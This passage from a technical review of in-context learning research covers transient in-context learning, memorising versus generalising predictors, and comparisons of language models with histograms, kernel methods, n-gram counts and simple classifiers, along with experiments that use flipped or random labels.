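| X with 25, Y with 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| W with 24, Z with 31 | No match to copy | 24 | 24, with 98.7% accuracy on such tests |
| W with 30, Z with 31 | No match to copy | 24 | Close to guessing |

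The last two rows show that the network used its stored knowledge only when the right label appeared somewhere in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. It resembles task location, since the context narrows down the options and the weights determine which one is right. A network can therefore fail a test of pure in-weights learning and still depend heavily on what it has memorised.

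The two strategies shared much of the same mechanism. In both, the second layer found a label in the context and copied it to the output, and the first layer determined which label that was. Early on, the first layer attached information about each image to the label that followed it, so the second layer could look for the label of a matching image. Later the first layer stopped doing this, and the second layer looked for the label that training had paired with the query.

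Singh and colleagues checked this by combining parts of the network from different points in training. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, in-context learning still rose and fell in almost the same way. When they fixed the first layer at an earlier point, the later change in strategy didn't happen.

They call the relationship "coopetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition. In their setup, in-context learning could not emerge quickly by itself. It relied on the slow development of the other strategy, which later displaced it. In-context learning did last when the matching image in the context was identical to the query rather than another drawing of the same character.

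### Pretraining as a shift between two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict when a network will change strategy, without examining its weights. They trained transformers on linear regression, classification, and predicting balls drawn from urns. In the urn task, a program creates *D* urns, each with its own proportions of ball types. Each training sequence is a series of draws from one urn, and the network has to predict the next ball.

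They compared each network with versions of the two ideal predictors that Raventós and colleagues used for regression. For the urns, the memorising predictor, M, assumes the current urn is one of the *D* training urns. The generalising predictor, G, assumes the urn could have any proportions, so it is exactly the histogram with a pseudo-count of 1.

After a short initial period, most of the networks behaved much like either M or G. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the output as a mixture of the two, in which *p* is the share of M:

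```
prediction = p × M + (1 − p) × G

ln[p / (1 − p)] = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M)
                  − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)
```

The second equation applies Bayes' rule to the choice between M and G, treating the training data as evidence. *L_G* and *L_M* are the predictors' average losses on the training tasks. Because these losses are logarithmic, each sequence should on average shift the log odds towards M by *L_G* − *L_M*. A perfect Bayesian learner would count every sequence in full, but networks improve more slowly as training continues, so the formula uses *N*^(1−α), where *N* is the number of training steps. The factor γ sets the overall rate.

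The last term favours simple solutions. *K_M* and *K_G* measure complexity as the length of the shortest program that implements each predictor. This length can't be calculated exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor and used the size of the smallest file they could get. M needs a list of all *D* tasks, while G needs only a general formula. The exponent β adjusts for how strongly a transformer's training penalises complexity.

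When *N* is small, the complexity term dominates and the network behaves like G. M has the lower training loss, so its advantage grows until it outweighs the cost of the list. The network then starts to treat new urns as if they were training urns. The two predictors have equal shares when

```
N = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ × (L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α))
```

More tasks delay this point by making the list longer and by shrinking M's advantage in loss, since a long list covers the possibilities almost as well as G does. For example, if α were 1/2, doubling the complexity term and halving the loss advantage would make the change take 16 times as long.

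Wurgaft and colleagues estimated α, β and γ from some of the training conditions and used them to predict the networks' outputs in others. They repeated this for networks of different widths, context lengths and task sizes. The predictions explained an average of 97% of the variance in outputs for linear regression and agreed with 92% of the outputs for classification. For the urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97. Wider networks memorised more, which appeared in the fitted equation as a weaker penalty on complexity.

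The equation fits very well for one with three adjustable numbers, but the researchers supplied M and G themselves. It predicts how a network divides its behaviour between these two strategies, without explaining how they develop during training. The fit covers only sequences from the training tasks, and late in training some networks moved towards M more slowly than predicted.

The results also qualify the task-diversity threshold of Raventós and colleagues. Above that threshold, extra training appeared only to bring networks closer to ridge regression. But in the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, so the threshold may partly reflect how long the networks were trained. Under the formula, however, the drift can take unlimited time when the list of tasks is so long that M and G make nearly the same predictions.

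"In-context learning fades" can mean different things. With the urns, M still learns from the draws, but its rule is fitted to the training urns, like the rule for the two kinds of coin. In the image experiments, the network largely stops using the label assignments given in the context.

### Generalisation as unfinished memorisation

The network may not need two separate strategies to show this pattern. Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that the generalising solution is a simplified version of the memorising one. They applied kernel regression to the linear regression task of Raventós and colleagues. Kernel regression predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and, unlike a neural network, can't develop new internal features.

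Their analysis shows that kernel regression learns the memorising predictor in stages, from simple terms to complex ones. It first predicts from the average training task. Next it learns a term that multiplies each example's input by its output, sums the products and applies the sum to the query. This term works for any task, so the error on new tasks falls. More complex terms then capture finer details of the list of training tasks and pull predictions towards those tasks, so the error on new tasks rises again.

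On this account, the number of training tasks matters mainly because a longer list of tasks looks more like the bell curve it was drawn from. Turnbull and Simon tested this by training transformers on lists of 256 tasks. They adjusted some of the lists, without changing their length, to remove excess kurtosis, a statistical difference from a bell curve. Transformers trained on the adjusted lists generalised throughout training, while those trained on ordinary lists began to memorise.

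The experiment is good evidence that the details of the task list affect when memorising begins. The kernel model is less convincing as an account of how well transformers learn, because its generalising term is close to the simple averaging method that Garg and colleagues' transformer easily beat. Turnbull and Simon also studied only linear regression and left natural language to later work.

### What this implies for the two loops, and for language models

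Brown and colleagues suggested that text might serve as a large collection of tasks for the outer loop. The image experiments support this, because clusters of rare characters produced in-context learning even though each character kept the same label across training sequences. But the outer loop in the bandit experiments could increase reward only by improving learning within an episode, while language-model training rewards accurate prediction by any means, so the same objective can favour learning from the context at first and memorising later.

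Text contains many details that aren't worth memorising, such as the names of characters in a novel that the model will read only once. If the theory of the two predictors and the gate is right, using context should keep its advantage over memorising for such details however long training lasts, provided new text keeps arriving. Repeated training on the same text could weaken that advantage.

There is much less evidence from language models. In their 2023 work, Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token representations from the LLaMA language models, and in-context learning again faded whenever it had appeared. But they trained only small networks on artificial sequences, and they call the lack of experiments on large language models perhaps their most significant limitation. They suggest that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural language may explain why nobody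 had reported fading in large models. They also warn that fading could become a problem as developers train small models for longer.

In their 2024 work, Chan and colleagues tested Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where a person lives, four with real names and cities and four with invented ones. The model learned all four real pairs and two of the invented pairs. They then added a contradictory statement to each question that the person lived in an imaginary city called Kjheergg.

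The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times, but the fine-tuned model did so only four times. It gave the memorised city twice, placing Kaitlyn in Kingston, for example, and twice produced a different made-up name. Even when it followed the context, it assigned the memorised answer a higher probability than the original model did. When the contradictory city was Toronto, the fine-tuned model almost always followed the context.

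Chan and colleagues conclude that in-context learning can be transient even in real language models. Their experiment shows that memorising a few facts can make a model less likely to follow its context on those facts. But it used only eight questions and a brief fine-tuning, and the two garbled city names suggest that fine-tuning may also have impaired the model's ability to copy an unfamiliar word. The experiment doesn't show that longer pretraining on varied text would make a model worse at learning new tasks from examples.

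## Language models compared with histograms, kernel estimates and nearest neighbours

Nobody can calculate the best possible predictions for ordinary text, so researchers often compare pretrained language models with standard statistical methods given the same data. The result depends heavily on which method they choose. A histogram, for example, is easy to beat on numerical data because it ignores the order of its bins, so a draw of 40 doesn't raise its forecast for 41.

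### Methods that rely on closeness

Kernel density estimation (KDE) does use the order of the numbers. It places a small bump of probability on each draw and averages the bumps. After *n* draws X_1 to X_n, the estimated density at *x* is

```
p(x) = (1 / (n × h)) × Σ_i K((x − X_i) / h)
```

The kernel K sets the shape of the bump, often a bell curve, and the bandwidth *h* sets its width. After a single draw of 40, a bell-shaped kernel with a bandwidth of 5 gives 40 a probability of about 8%, 45 about 5%, and 60 almost nothing. From the same draw, a histogram with 100 bins and a pseudo-count of 1 gives 40 only about 2%.

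KDE therefore assumes, before any data arrive, that the source is smooth on the scale of the bandwidth. This assumption suits people's heights better than shop prices, which cluster at endings such as .99. Narrower bumps become safer as draws accumulate, so statisticians usually shrink the bandwidth in proportion to *n*^(−1/5). At that rate, halving the bandwidth takes 32 times as much data.

Two related methods predict an output *y* for a new input *x* from earlier input-output pairs:

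```
Nearest neighbours:  y = (1/k) × Σ y_i  over the k examples closest to x
Kernel regression:   y = Σ_i y_i K(x, x_i) / Σ_i K(x, x_i)
```

Nearest neighbours gives equal weight to the *k* closest examples and ignores the rest. Kernel regression uses all the examples but gives more weight to the closer ones. Both assume that similar inputs have similar outputs and depend on a sensible measure of similarity. Neither can follow a trend beyond the examples. If the examples are *y* = 2*x* for whole numbers from 1 to 10, both methods predict at most 20 for an input of 50, while a fitted line predicts 100.

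### Forecasting two-digit numbers

Liu and colleagues compared language models with a histogram and a kernel density estimate on the simplest version of this problem. They sampled up to 200 independent numbers from a source, wrote each with two digits, and gave a model the comma-separated list without instructions. They tested several sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and Google's Gemma, and a model from Mistral AI.

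These models write a number one digit at a time, so Liu and colleagues could extract a forecast for all 100 numbers. They multiplied the model's probability for each first digit by its probability for each second digit given that first digit. If a model gives 4 a probability of 0.3 as the first digit, and gives 7 a probability of 0.2 after a 4, its forecast probability for 47 is 0.06.

To measure the gap between two forecasts *p* and *q*, they used the Hellinger distance:

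```
H(p, q) = √[ ½ × Σ_i (√p_i − √q_i)² ]
```

The distance is 0 for identical forecasts and 1 for forecasts that have no possible outcome in common. They also plotted the forecasts on a two-dimensional map that preserves about 90% of the variation in these distances. As a model receives more numbers, its forecasts move across the map from near-uniform towards the true distribution.

Most of the reported results are for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2 and the KDE came close to the true distribution within 200 draws from a wide bell curve. When the bell curve was narrow, LLaMA-2 still came close, but the KDE was slower. The histogram was the slowest of the three on every bell curve.

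Uniform sources are harder for kernel methods because kernels blur their sharp edges. On a wide uniform source, the estimates from LLaMA-2 and the KDE both moved quickly to the bell curve that most resembled it, stayed near that curve for a while, then slowly approached the true distribution. On a narrow uniform source, the KDE did worse, while LLaMA-2's estimate reached the true distribution. Even with few draws, LLaMA-2's path differed from the one it took for a narrow bell curve.

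The histogram converges slowly largely because of its pseudo-count. After 200 draws, the imaginary observations still make up a third of its total. Liu and colleagues found that histograms with smaller pseudo-counts converged faster but more erratically.

The KDE's trouble with narrow sources also came from a setting. Its bandwidth in the main comparison depended only on the number of draws, whereas a common alternative called Silverman's rule also uses their spread:

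```
h = 0.9 × min(σ, IQR / 1.34) × n^(−1/5)
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the draws, and IQR is the width of the range that contains their middle half. For 200 draws from a bell curve, the rule gives a bandwidth of about 6 if σ is 20 and about 1 if σ is 3. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report that a KDE with this rule converged at least as fast as LLaMA-2. They consider the comparison unfair to LLaMA-2, because nobody had told it that the task was to estimate a distribution. They also say they wanted to understand how LLaMA-2's forecasts develop rather than to rank it against other methods. That is reasonable, but the main comparison therefore gives no reason to think LLaMA-2 estimates distributions better than a textbook method does.

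The limit of 200 draws also affects the comparison. Liu and colleagues chose it because LLaMA-2's accuracy usually stopped improving at around that point. A histogram's error keeps falling with more draws, so it should catch up with LLaMA-2 on a long enough list.

### A kernel that changes with the data

LLaMA-2's forecasts tended to stay close to bell curves, much as the KDE's did. This led Liu and colleagues to ask whether a more flexible KDE could imitate the model. They used a kernel with an adjustable shape *s*:

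```
K_s(u) = b × exp(−|b × u|^s) / Z
```

The constants *b* and *Z* depend on the shape *s* and keep the kernel's spread and total probability fixed. A shape of 2 gives a bell curve, a shape of 1 gives a sharper peak with longer tails, and a very large value gives a flat-topped box. For each number of draws, they chose the bandwidth and shape that brought the KDE closest to LLaMA-2's forecast.

The adjusted KDE followed LLaMA-2 closely, with small differences, including on randomly generated distributions with irregular shapes. On a narrow bell curve, the fitted bandwidth shrank much faster than *n*^(−1/5). The fitted shape parameter rose from about 0.1 to about 1, but the estimates became less certain after roughly 20 draws. A value of 0.1 gives a kernel with a sharp spike and very long tails, so LLaMA-2 at first raised its forecasts mainly for the exact numbers it had received, somewhat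 as a histogram does.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that this kernel has only two parameters, but they refitted both at every number of draws, so imitating a run of 200 forecasts takes 400 fitted values. A stricter test would fix in advance how the bandwidth and shape change with the number of draws, then apply the same schedule to new sources. The close fit is still informative because the same method could not imitate a histogram well.

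The results support the view that LLaMA-2 has a better rule than the histogram for these sources, and that the rule resembles a kernel method. The numbers 39 and 40 share no digits, so a model that spreads probability from one to the other must have learned from its training text that they are close. The histogram lacks this information, but a statistician can give it to a KDE in one line of code, so LLaMA-2's advantage over the histogram is weak evidence of a sophisticated learning rule.

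Liu and colleagues found very similar paths for LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral, and speculate that language models may converge on one method for this task. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) found larger differences between models in an experiment with strings of random tokens from a limited alphabet. After 100 tokens, LLaMA-2 models gave almost all their probability to tokens in the alphabet, but the other models did not do nearly as well. With a 26-token alphabet and a pseudo-count of 1, a histogram over LLaMA-2's whole vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would still give more than 99% of its probability to tokens outside the alphabet after 100 tokens. Again, a much smaller pseudo-count would remove most of the difference between the histogram and LLaMA-2.

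### Learned prior, learned rule or memorised data

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues describe researchers as divided over whether in-context learning comes from memorising vast amounts of data or from a symbolic algorithm that develops in training. The results with two-digit numbers fit neither account well. LLaMA-2 could not have memorised the draws, because they were random, and a standard method with a few adjustments reproduces most of its behaviour. A better explanation is that LLaMA-2 has a learned prior, meaning expectations from training about which sources are likely. It would then expect nearby numbers to have similar probabilities.

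A learned prior is hard to separate from a learned rule, because applying Bayes' theorem to any prior produces a rule. One test is to give the simple estimator the same prior. If it then matches the language model, the prior explains the model's advantage, and we needn't suppose that the model found structure the estimator can't represent. A more general learned rule should keep its advantage after this adjustment and should also work on sources that were rare in training. If the advantage comes from memorised data instead, it should disappear on data drawn from a newly invented formula.

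### Numerical regression in a prompt

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, extended the comparison from distributions to functions. They tested 12 language models on regression problems written as text, with each input on a line such as "Feature 1: 0.42", followed by the output. They also ran most of the common regression methods in standard software packages on the same data. In the main tests of linear functions, each prompt contained 50 examples, and they repeated every test with 100 sets of random data.

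One of the problems had three inputs, of which only one affected the output. These are the average errors:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Claude 3 Opus's error of 0.12 is about as low as any method could get, because the researchers rounded the inputs to two decimals. Rounding changes each input by 0.0025 on average, and the coefficients averaged about 50. A rule that copied the output of the nearest example would have an average error above 1, even if it compared examples only on the input that mattered. So the model was doing something much closer to fitting a line than to looking up a neighbour, and it must have estimated the slope from the prompt because the slope was new each time.

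Claude 3 Opus's large lead over random forests and gradient boosting is less impressive because both methods combine many decision trees, which approximate a sloping line with a series of steps and so need a lot of examples. A method that assumes a linear relationship will beat them when the relationship is linear. Linear regression makes that assumption, and it did slightly better than Claude 3 Opus. The comparison supports the view that the model combines a learned prior with estimation from the examples, but explaining the results doesn't require a rule better than the standard one. Vacareanu and colleagues also used default settings for all the conventional methods.

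On curved functions, they began with three benchmark problems that the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 1991. In the second of these, Claude 3 Opus beat every conventional method except a linear regression that also received polynomial terms. The formula looks difficult:

```
y = √[ x_1² + (x_2 × x_3 − 1 / (x_2 × x_4))² ]
```

For the inputs used, though, the final fraction is never more than about 0.008, and the product of *x_2* and *x_3* is usually much larger than *x_1*. Multiplying two of the four inputs therefore gives nearly the right answer most of the time. Both a language model and the regression with polynomial terms could do well by finding that product.

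The formula is also a well-known benchmark, so it may have appeared in a model's training data even if the particular numbers were new. To reduce this risk, Vacareanu and colleagues invented new functions. One was a rising line with waves on it, *y* = *x* + 10 sin(5π*x*/100) + 10 cos(6π*x*/100), for *x* between 0 and 100. Eight of the ten most accurate methods on this function were language models. DBRX, a model with publicly available weights, beat all the conventional methods. This is good evidence that memorised data isn't the whole explanation, although a smooth curve with one input still suits a model biased towards simple patterns.

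The language models did poorly when the outputs came from neural networks with random weights, though they generally still beat crude guesses such as the average of the earlier outputs. Garg and colleagues' small transformer did well on such functions, but it had trained on millions of them. Few people write out the inputs and outputs of random neural networks, so it makes sense that models trained on text have no useful prior for them. A general-purpose learner should depend less on whether its training text contained similar functions.

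Vacareanu and colleagues also measured regret, the extra error accumulated over a sequence of predictions compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Some language models had sublinear regret, so their average extra error per prediction fell as examples accumulated. This confirms that these models improve with examples, but the histogram also has sublinear regret on coin flips.

Transformers can also do well on familiar functions by using a rule that fails on others. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested transformers on polynomials without noise, where the examples determine the function exactly. The transformers were nearly perfect on inputs and functions like those in training, but their accuracy fell sharply when the distribution of either shifted. A standard polynomial fit would make no error in either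 case. Naim and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's final normalisation step, which limits how large its outputs can become, and to its attention, which concentrates on a small part of the context. The limit on outputs may matter less for a language model, which can write a large number digit by digit.

### Averaging over similar examples

Kernel methods may also describe how language models handle non-numerical tasks. *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that Bayesian prediction from a prompt approaches the kernel-regression formula above as the number of examples grows. It also reports that attention and internal features in language models behave as kernel regression predicts.

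On this account, a model that classifies film reviews compares the new review with the ones in its prompt and takes a weighted average of their labels. If the prompt contains a positive review with similarity 0.8 to the new one and a negative review with similarity 0.2, the forecast for "positive" is 80%. The result depends on how similarity is measured. A kernel that compares individual letters would be useless for judging sentiment, but a language model can compare reviews by features it learned in pretraining.

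If Han and colleagues are right, in-context learning could be a fixed, very simple averaging rule applied to a measure of similarity learned through enormous training. That would explain how a model can learn a new labelling of familiar material from a few examples, and why it struggles when its features don't capture the relevant similarity. Similarly, Kirsch and colleagues' transformer did much better on photographs when given features from a network trained on photographs. But averaging alone can't fully explain in-context learning, because it can't extend a trend beyond the range of outputs in its examples.

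Han and colleagues' kernel compares examples within one prompt and describes the inner loop. It differs from the kernel in Turnbull and Simon's use of kernel regression, described above, which compares whole prompts with the prompts used in training and so describes how the outer loop might learn.

### Artificial languages and counting

A single histogram ignores the order of its data, which makes it a poor baseline for language. An n-gram model corrects this by keeping a separate histogram for each short sequence of preceding symbols. For a 3-gram model built from the prompt alone, the forecast for symbol *c* after *a* and *b* is

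```
p(c | a, b) = (times a b c occurs in the prompt) / (times a b occurs with a symbol after it)
```

This model starts over with each prompt and, unlike the n-gram models mentioned earlier, uses no counts from training text. When the prompt has no match for the last two symbols, it can fall back on a shorter match.

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, compared such models with networks they trained from scratch on artificial languages. A program generated each language from a random automaton, a set of 4 to 12 states connected by arrows. Each arrow carries a symbol, and at most four arrows, all equally likely, lead out of each state. Following the arrows produces a string. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and all the test languages were new to the networks.

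The best forecast would average over every language the program could have generated, but nobody knows an efficient way to calculate it. Akyürek and colleagues instead used two standard methods, n-gram models and the Baum–Welch algorithm, which estimates the hidden automaton from the strings. With enough training data, transformers predicted the next symbol more accurately than the n-gram models. Most of the other architectures, including several recurrent networks, did worse than both standard methods unless they had a very large amount of training data.

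They then compared the methods' forecasts with each other, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. A distance of 0 means identical forecasts. These are the distances from a 12-layer transformer's forecasts over the first 100 symbols:

| Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|
| N-gram counts combined by a small trained network | 0.16 |
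| 3-gram model | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch algorithm | 0.31 |
| True probabilities | 0.36 |

The transformer's forecasts were thus closer to a counting method's than to those of an algorithm that looks for the automaton. A transformer with only two layers was closest to a 2-gram model, at a distance of 0.20.

The method in the first row uses a small network, trained on many languages, to combine the prompt's statistics on single symbols, pairs and triples. The network can learn from training, for example, that only a few symbols can ever follow a given state, which counts from a short prompt cannot establish. The method is a more elaborate version of the histogram whose pseudo-count was learned from many coins. It also passes the test of giving a simple method the same prior as the transformer, since its forecasts came closest to the transformer's.

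This is evidence of learning to learn, because training across languages produced a rule that predicted new languages better than a fixed counting rule. But the rule appears to be an improved way of counting, suited to one family of languages. Counting in context also seems useful for ordinary text. When Akyürek and colleagues built n-gram matching into language models with 340 million weights, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by up to 6.7%.

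### A formal definition and nine tasks

De Wynter combined a formal definition of learning with one of the largest comparisons between prompted language models and simple methods. The definition comes from PAC theory, which Wies and colleagues had used to analyse task location. A learner receives labelled examples from a distribution P. It has learned the task if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new data is at most ε, even when the new data come from a different distribution Q. Both ε and δ must be below one half.

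PAC theory places no restriction on how a learner works, so a language model with examples in its prompt can count as one. Its fixed weights and its prompt together define a function from a new input to a label, and PAC theory's definition of learning applies to that function's errors. De Wynter claims on this basis that in-context learning counts as learning in the mathematical sense.

The argument is a reply to people who say that learning requires a change in the weights. It doesn't distinguish a trained learner from an untrained one, though, because a nearest-neighbour rule also takes labelled examples and returns labels for new inputs. The requirement to succeed under any distribution Q is also stricter than the usual PAC condition, in which the test data come from the same distribution as the examples, and many ordinary statistical methods would fail the stricter requirement.

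De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks. Eight were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a string contains "abcabb", whether a path through a maze is valid, and whether a vending machine ends with the right balance. The ninth was to give the vending machine's final balance. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and some also included a description of the task, the rules that generated the data, or step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). Each model made about 1.89 million predictions.

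Several controls addressed memorisation. Programs generated the data, mostly from arbitrary symbols, so the test items were unlikely to be in the models' training data. De Wynter also gave 5% of the items the wrong label. A model that learned the true rule should therefore score about 95%, and a higher score could indicate memorised answers. This check does not rule out prior knowledge of the task, because a model that recognised a familiar problem, such as checking whether a string has an even number of zeros, would also score about 95%.

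Another control replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy started very low but came close to that of normal prompts as examples were added. Enough examples thus made the description unnecessary, the reverse of Reynolds and McDonell's translation experiment, where a good description worked without examples. The results presumably differed because the models had not already learned this task as completely as they had learned French.

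But part of the improvement came from learning the answer format. On one yes-or-no maze task, average accuracy with examples alone rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. Guessing should be right about half the time, so the 9% mostly reflects answers in the wrong format, which de Wynter counted as errors. The rise from 9% to 50% could come entirely from learning the format.

### Simple methods with more data

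For five of the tasks, de Wynter also trained decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network, and reported the best of the three. The first column of results averages over the language models with the prompt that worked best on average, and the second gives the highest score of any single model:

| Task | Language models, average | Best language model | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
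| Even number of zeros | 80% | 90% | 95% (small neural network) |
| Contains "abcabb" | 94% | 96% | 87% (nearest neighbours) |
| Second half reverses the first | 61% | 77% | 72% (nearest neighbours) |
| Result of adding and removing items from a stack | 73% | 92% | 72% (nearest neighbours) |
| Vending machine balance is correct | 81% | 94% | 84% (decision tree) |

The simple methods beat the average language model on three of the five tasks, but the best language model lost only on the first. The averages for the reversal and stack tasks leave out models that ran out of space for their answers.

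These figures can't show which method learns faster, because the simple methods trained on 2,000 examples and the language models received at most 100. A language model that nearly matches a decision tree with one-twentieth of the data may be the more efficient learner. But many of the language models' prompts included a description of the task, which a decision tree can't use. A fairer test of the learning rule would give each method the same 100 examples and no description.

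De Wynter bases the case for limited generality more on changes in the data and differences between tasks. The test sets differed from the examples by increasing amounts, for instance because the automaton that generated the strings used different probabilities. Accuracy fell with every type of normal prompt as this gap grew. It fell most steeply with chain of thought, at more than three times the rate with examples alone, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models. The simple methods also lost accuracy on shifted data, except when counting zeros, so the weakness isn't limited to language models.

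Performance also varied between tasks that are formally similar. Finding "abcabb" and checking a route through a maze both require only a fixed amount of memory, yet average accuracy was 94% on the first and 63% on the second. When the task was to calculate the vending machine's balance, accuracy never rose above 20% and barely improved with more examples. A general-purpose learner should be more consistent, although tasks in the same formal category aren't necessarily equally difficult to learn from 100 examples.

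De Wynter attributes these limits to autoregression, the process of predicting one token at a time from the preceding text, and concludes that it is not a robust way to learn. The experiments support the observation that the learning was uneven, but they don't show that autoregression was the cause, because all four language models were autoregressive.

The four models date from 2023 and 2024. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and methods that call a model several times for one question. The data also contained almost no natural language. These limits could affect the results, because a model that checks a maze route step by step can carry out a procedure that it couldn't complete in one short answer, and familiar text would let a model use far more of its prior knowledge. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better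 on these tasks, but still to have trouble with complex problems, shifted data and consistency between related tasks.

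## Tests on large language models: locating a known task or learning a new one

De Wynter's tasks consisted mostly of arbitrary symbols, so the models had to get much of what they needed from the prompt. When tasks use ordinary language, models may need less from it. If a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and a model labels the next review correctly, it may have learned from the examples how reviews and labels go together, or it may have recognised sentiment classification, a task it had already learned in pretraining. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations by changing only the labels in the prompt.

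### What a change of labels can show

At one extreme, a model could use the examples only to locate a known task and then answer from its weights; at the other, it could learn the relation between inputs and labels entirely from the prompt.

| Labels in the examples | Model that only locates the task | Model that learns the mapping from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct label | Correct label |
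| Random | Correct label | A guess |
| Flipped ("positive" for bad reviews) | Correct label | Flipped label |
| "Foo" and "bar" instead of the usual words | A guess | The right one of "foo" and "bar" |

Following flipped labels is limited evidence of learning. There are only two ways to assign two labels, so the examples need to supply only one bit of information, and the model's ability to tell a good review from a bad one can still come from its weights. A nearest-neighbour rule with a good measure of similarity would also follow flipped or made-up labels. These experiments therefore help show whether a mapping comes from the prompt or from the weights, but not whether training has produced a faster way of learning.

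### Random labels do surprisingly little harm

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. They extracted answers in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, and the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. They put 16 examples in each prompt and used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six of these.

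Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. A classifier trained from scratch on 16 randomly labelled examples would have nothing to learn, so these models must have already had the mapping from inputs to labels. Even examples whose labels were always wrong were better than no examples. With always-wrong labels, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from examples on multiple-choice questions, but its classification performance fell by nearly 10%.

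Other features of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with random sentences from elsewhere, scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points. When they used random English words as labels, scores fell by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but hardly at all with the channel method. They concluded that the examples mainly show the model what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and how the prompt is laid out. This information helps the model locate a task.

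One of the six models, MetaICL, had received extra training on many tasks with examples in the prompt, which is literally an outer loop. It lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points with random labels, less than the other models. Explicit meta-training had apparently made it better at recognising tasks and less dependent on the input-label mapping in the prompt. This is probably because labels such as "positive" keep their meaning from task to task, so a model rarely needs to relearn them during training. Similarly, Chan and colleagues found in their image experiments that varying labels between sequences favoured in-context learning.

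The results are less convincing for some of the other models. Several that used the direct method were not clearly better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave five families of models from OpenAI and Google prompts with 16 examples per class, and flipped a growing share of the labels to contradict what the models had learned in pretraining. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50% on two-way questions.

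The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when every label was flipped, so it gave the flipped answer 77.5% of the time. Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and often never dropped below 50%. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override pretrained associations emerges as models get larger.

The evidence on size is less clear than this suggests. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, yet flipped labels only reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues count it as a small model because it behaves like one, which makes the argument partly circular. OpenAI had also not published the sizes of its newer models. Google's PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because they were trained on the same data and differ only in size.

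In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, and extra examples helped large models more. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights scored close to chance, while the one with 540 billion scored well above it. On easier tasks, such as judging film reviews, even small models scored above chance.

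Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, raised the smallest PaLM model's accuracy with meaningless labels by 9.6 points. With flipped labels, the untuned PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, but the tuned models' accuracy never fell below chance. The tuning improved the models' ability to learn a new mapping, but it strengthened their existing associations even more.

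### Recognition and learning as separate curves

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure the two abilities separately. They define task recognition as a prediction that depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt but not on how they are paired:

```
p(y | x, pairs (x_1, y_1) … (x_K, y_K)) = p(y | x, {x_1 … x_K}, {y_1 … y_K})
```

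Shuffling the labels among the examples would make no difference to such a model. For task learning, by contrast, the pairing is essential.

"What In-Context Learning 'Learns' In-Context" (Pan et al., 2023) tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets, using correct, random or abstract labels in the examples. The random labels measured how well models recognize a known task, and the abstract labels, such as numbers, measured how well they learn a new one. In the abstract condition, the researchers removed the instructions from the prompt and reassigned the numbers for every test question, because they had found that models associate "0" with negative reviews.

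With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same as models grew and as examples were added. Given eight examples, even GPT-3's smallest version, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above guessing. With abstract labels, small models gained little from more examples, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the normal labels. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

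This qualifies the result of Min and colleagues. Small models given few examples do rely mostly on recognizing a known task, but the performance gap between correct and random labels widens with larger models and longer prompts. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities to recognize known tasks and learn new ones compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

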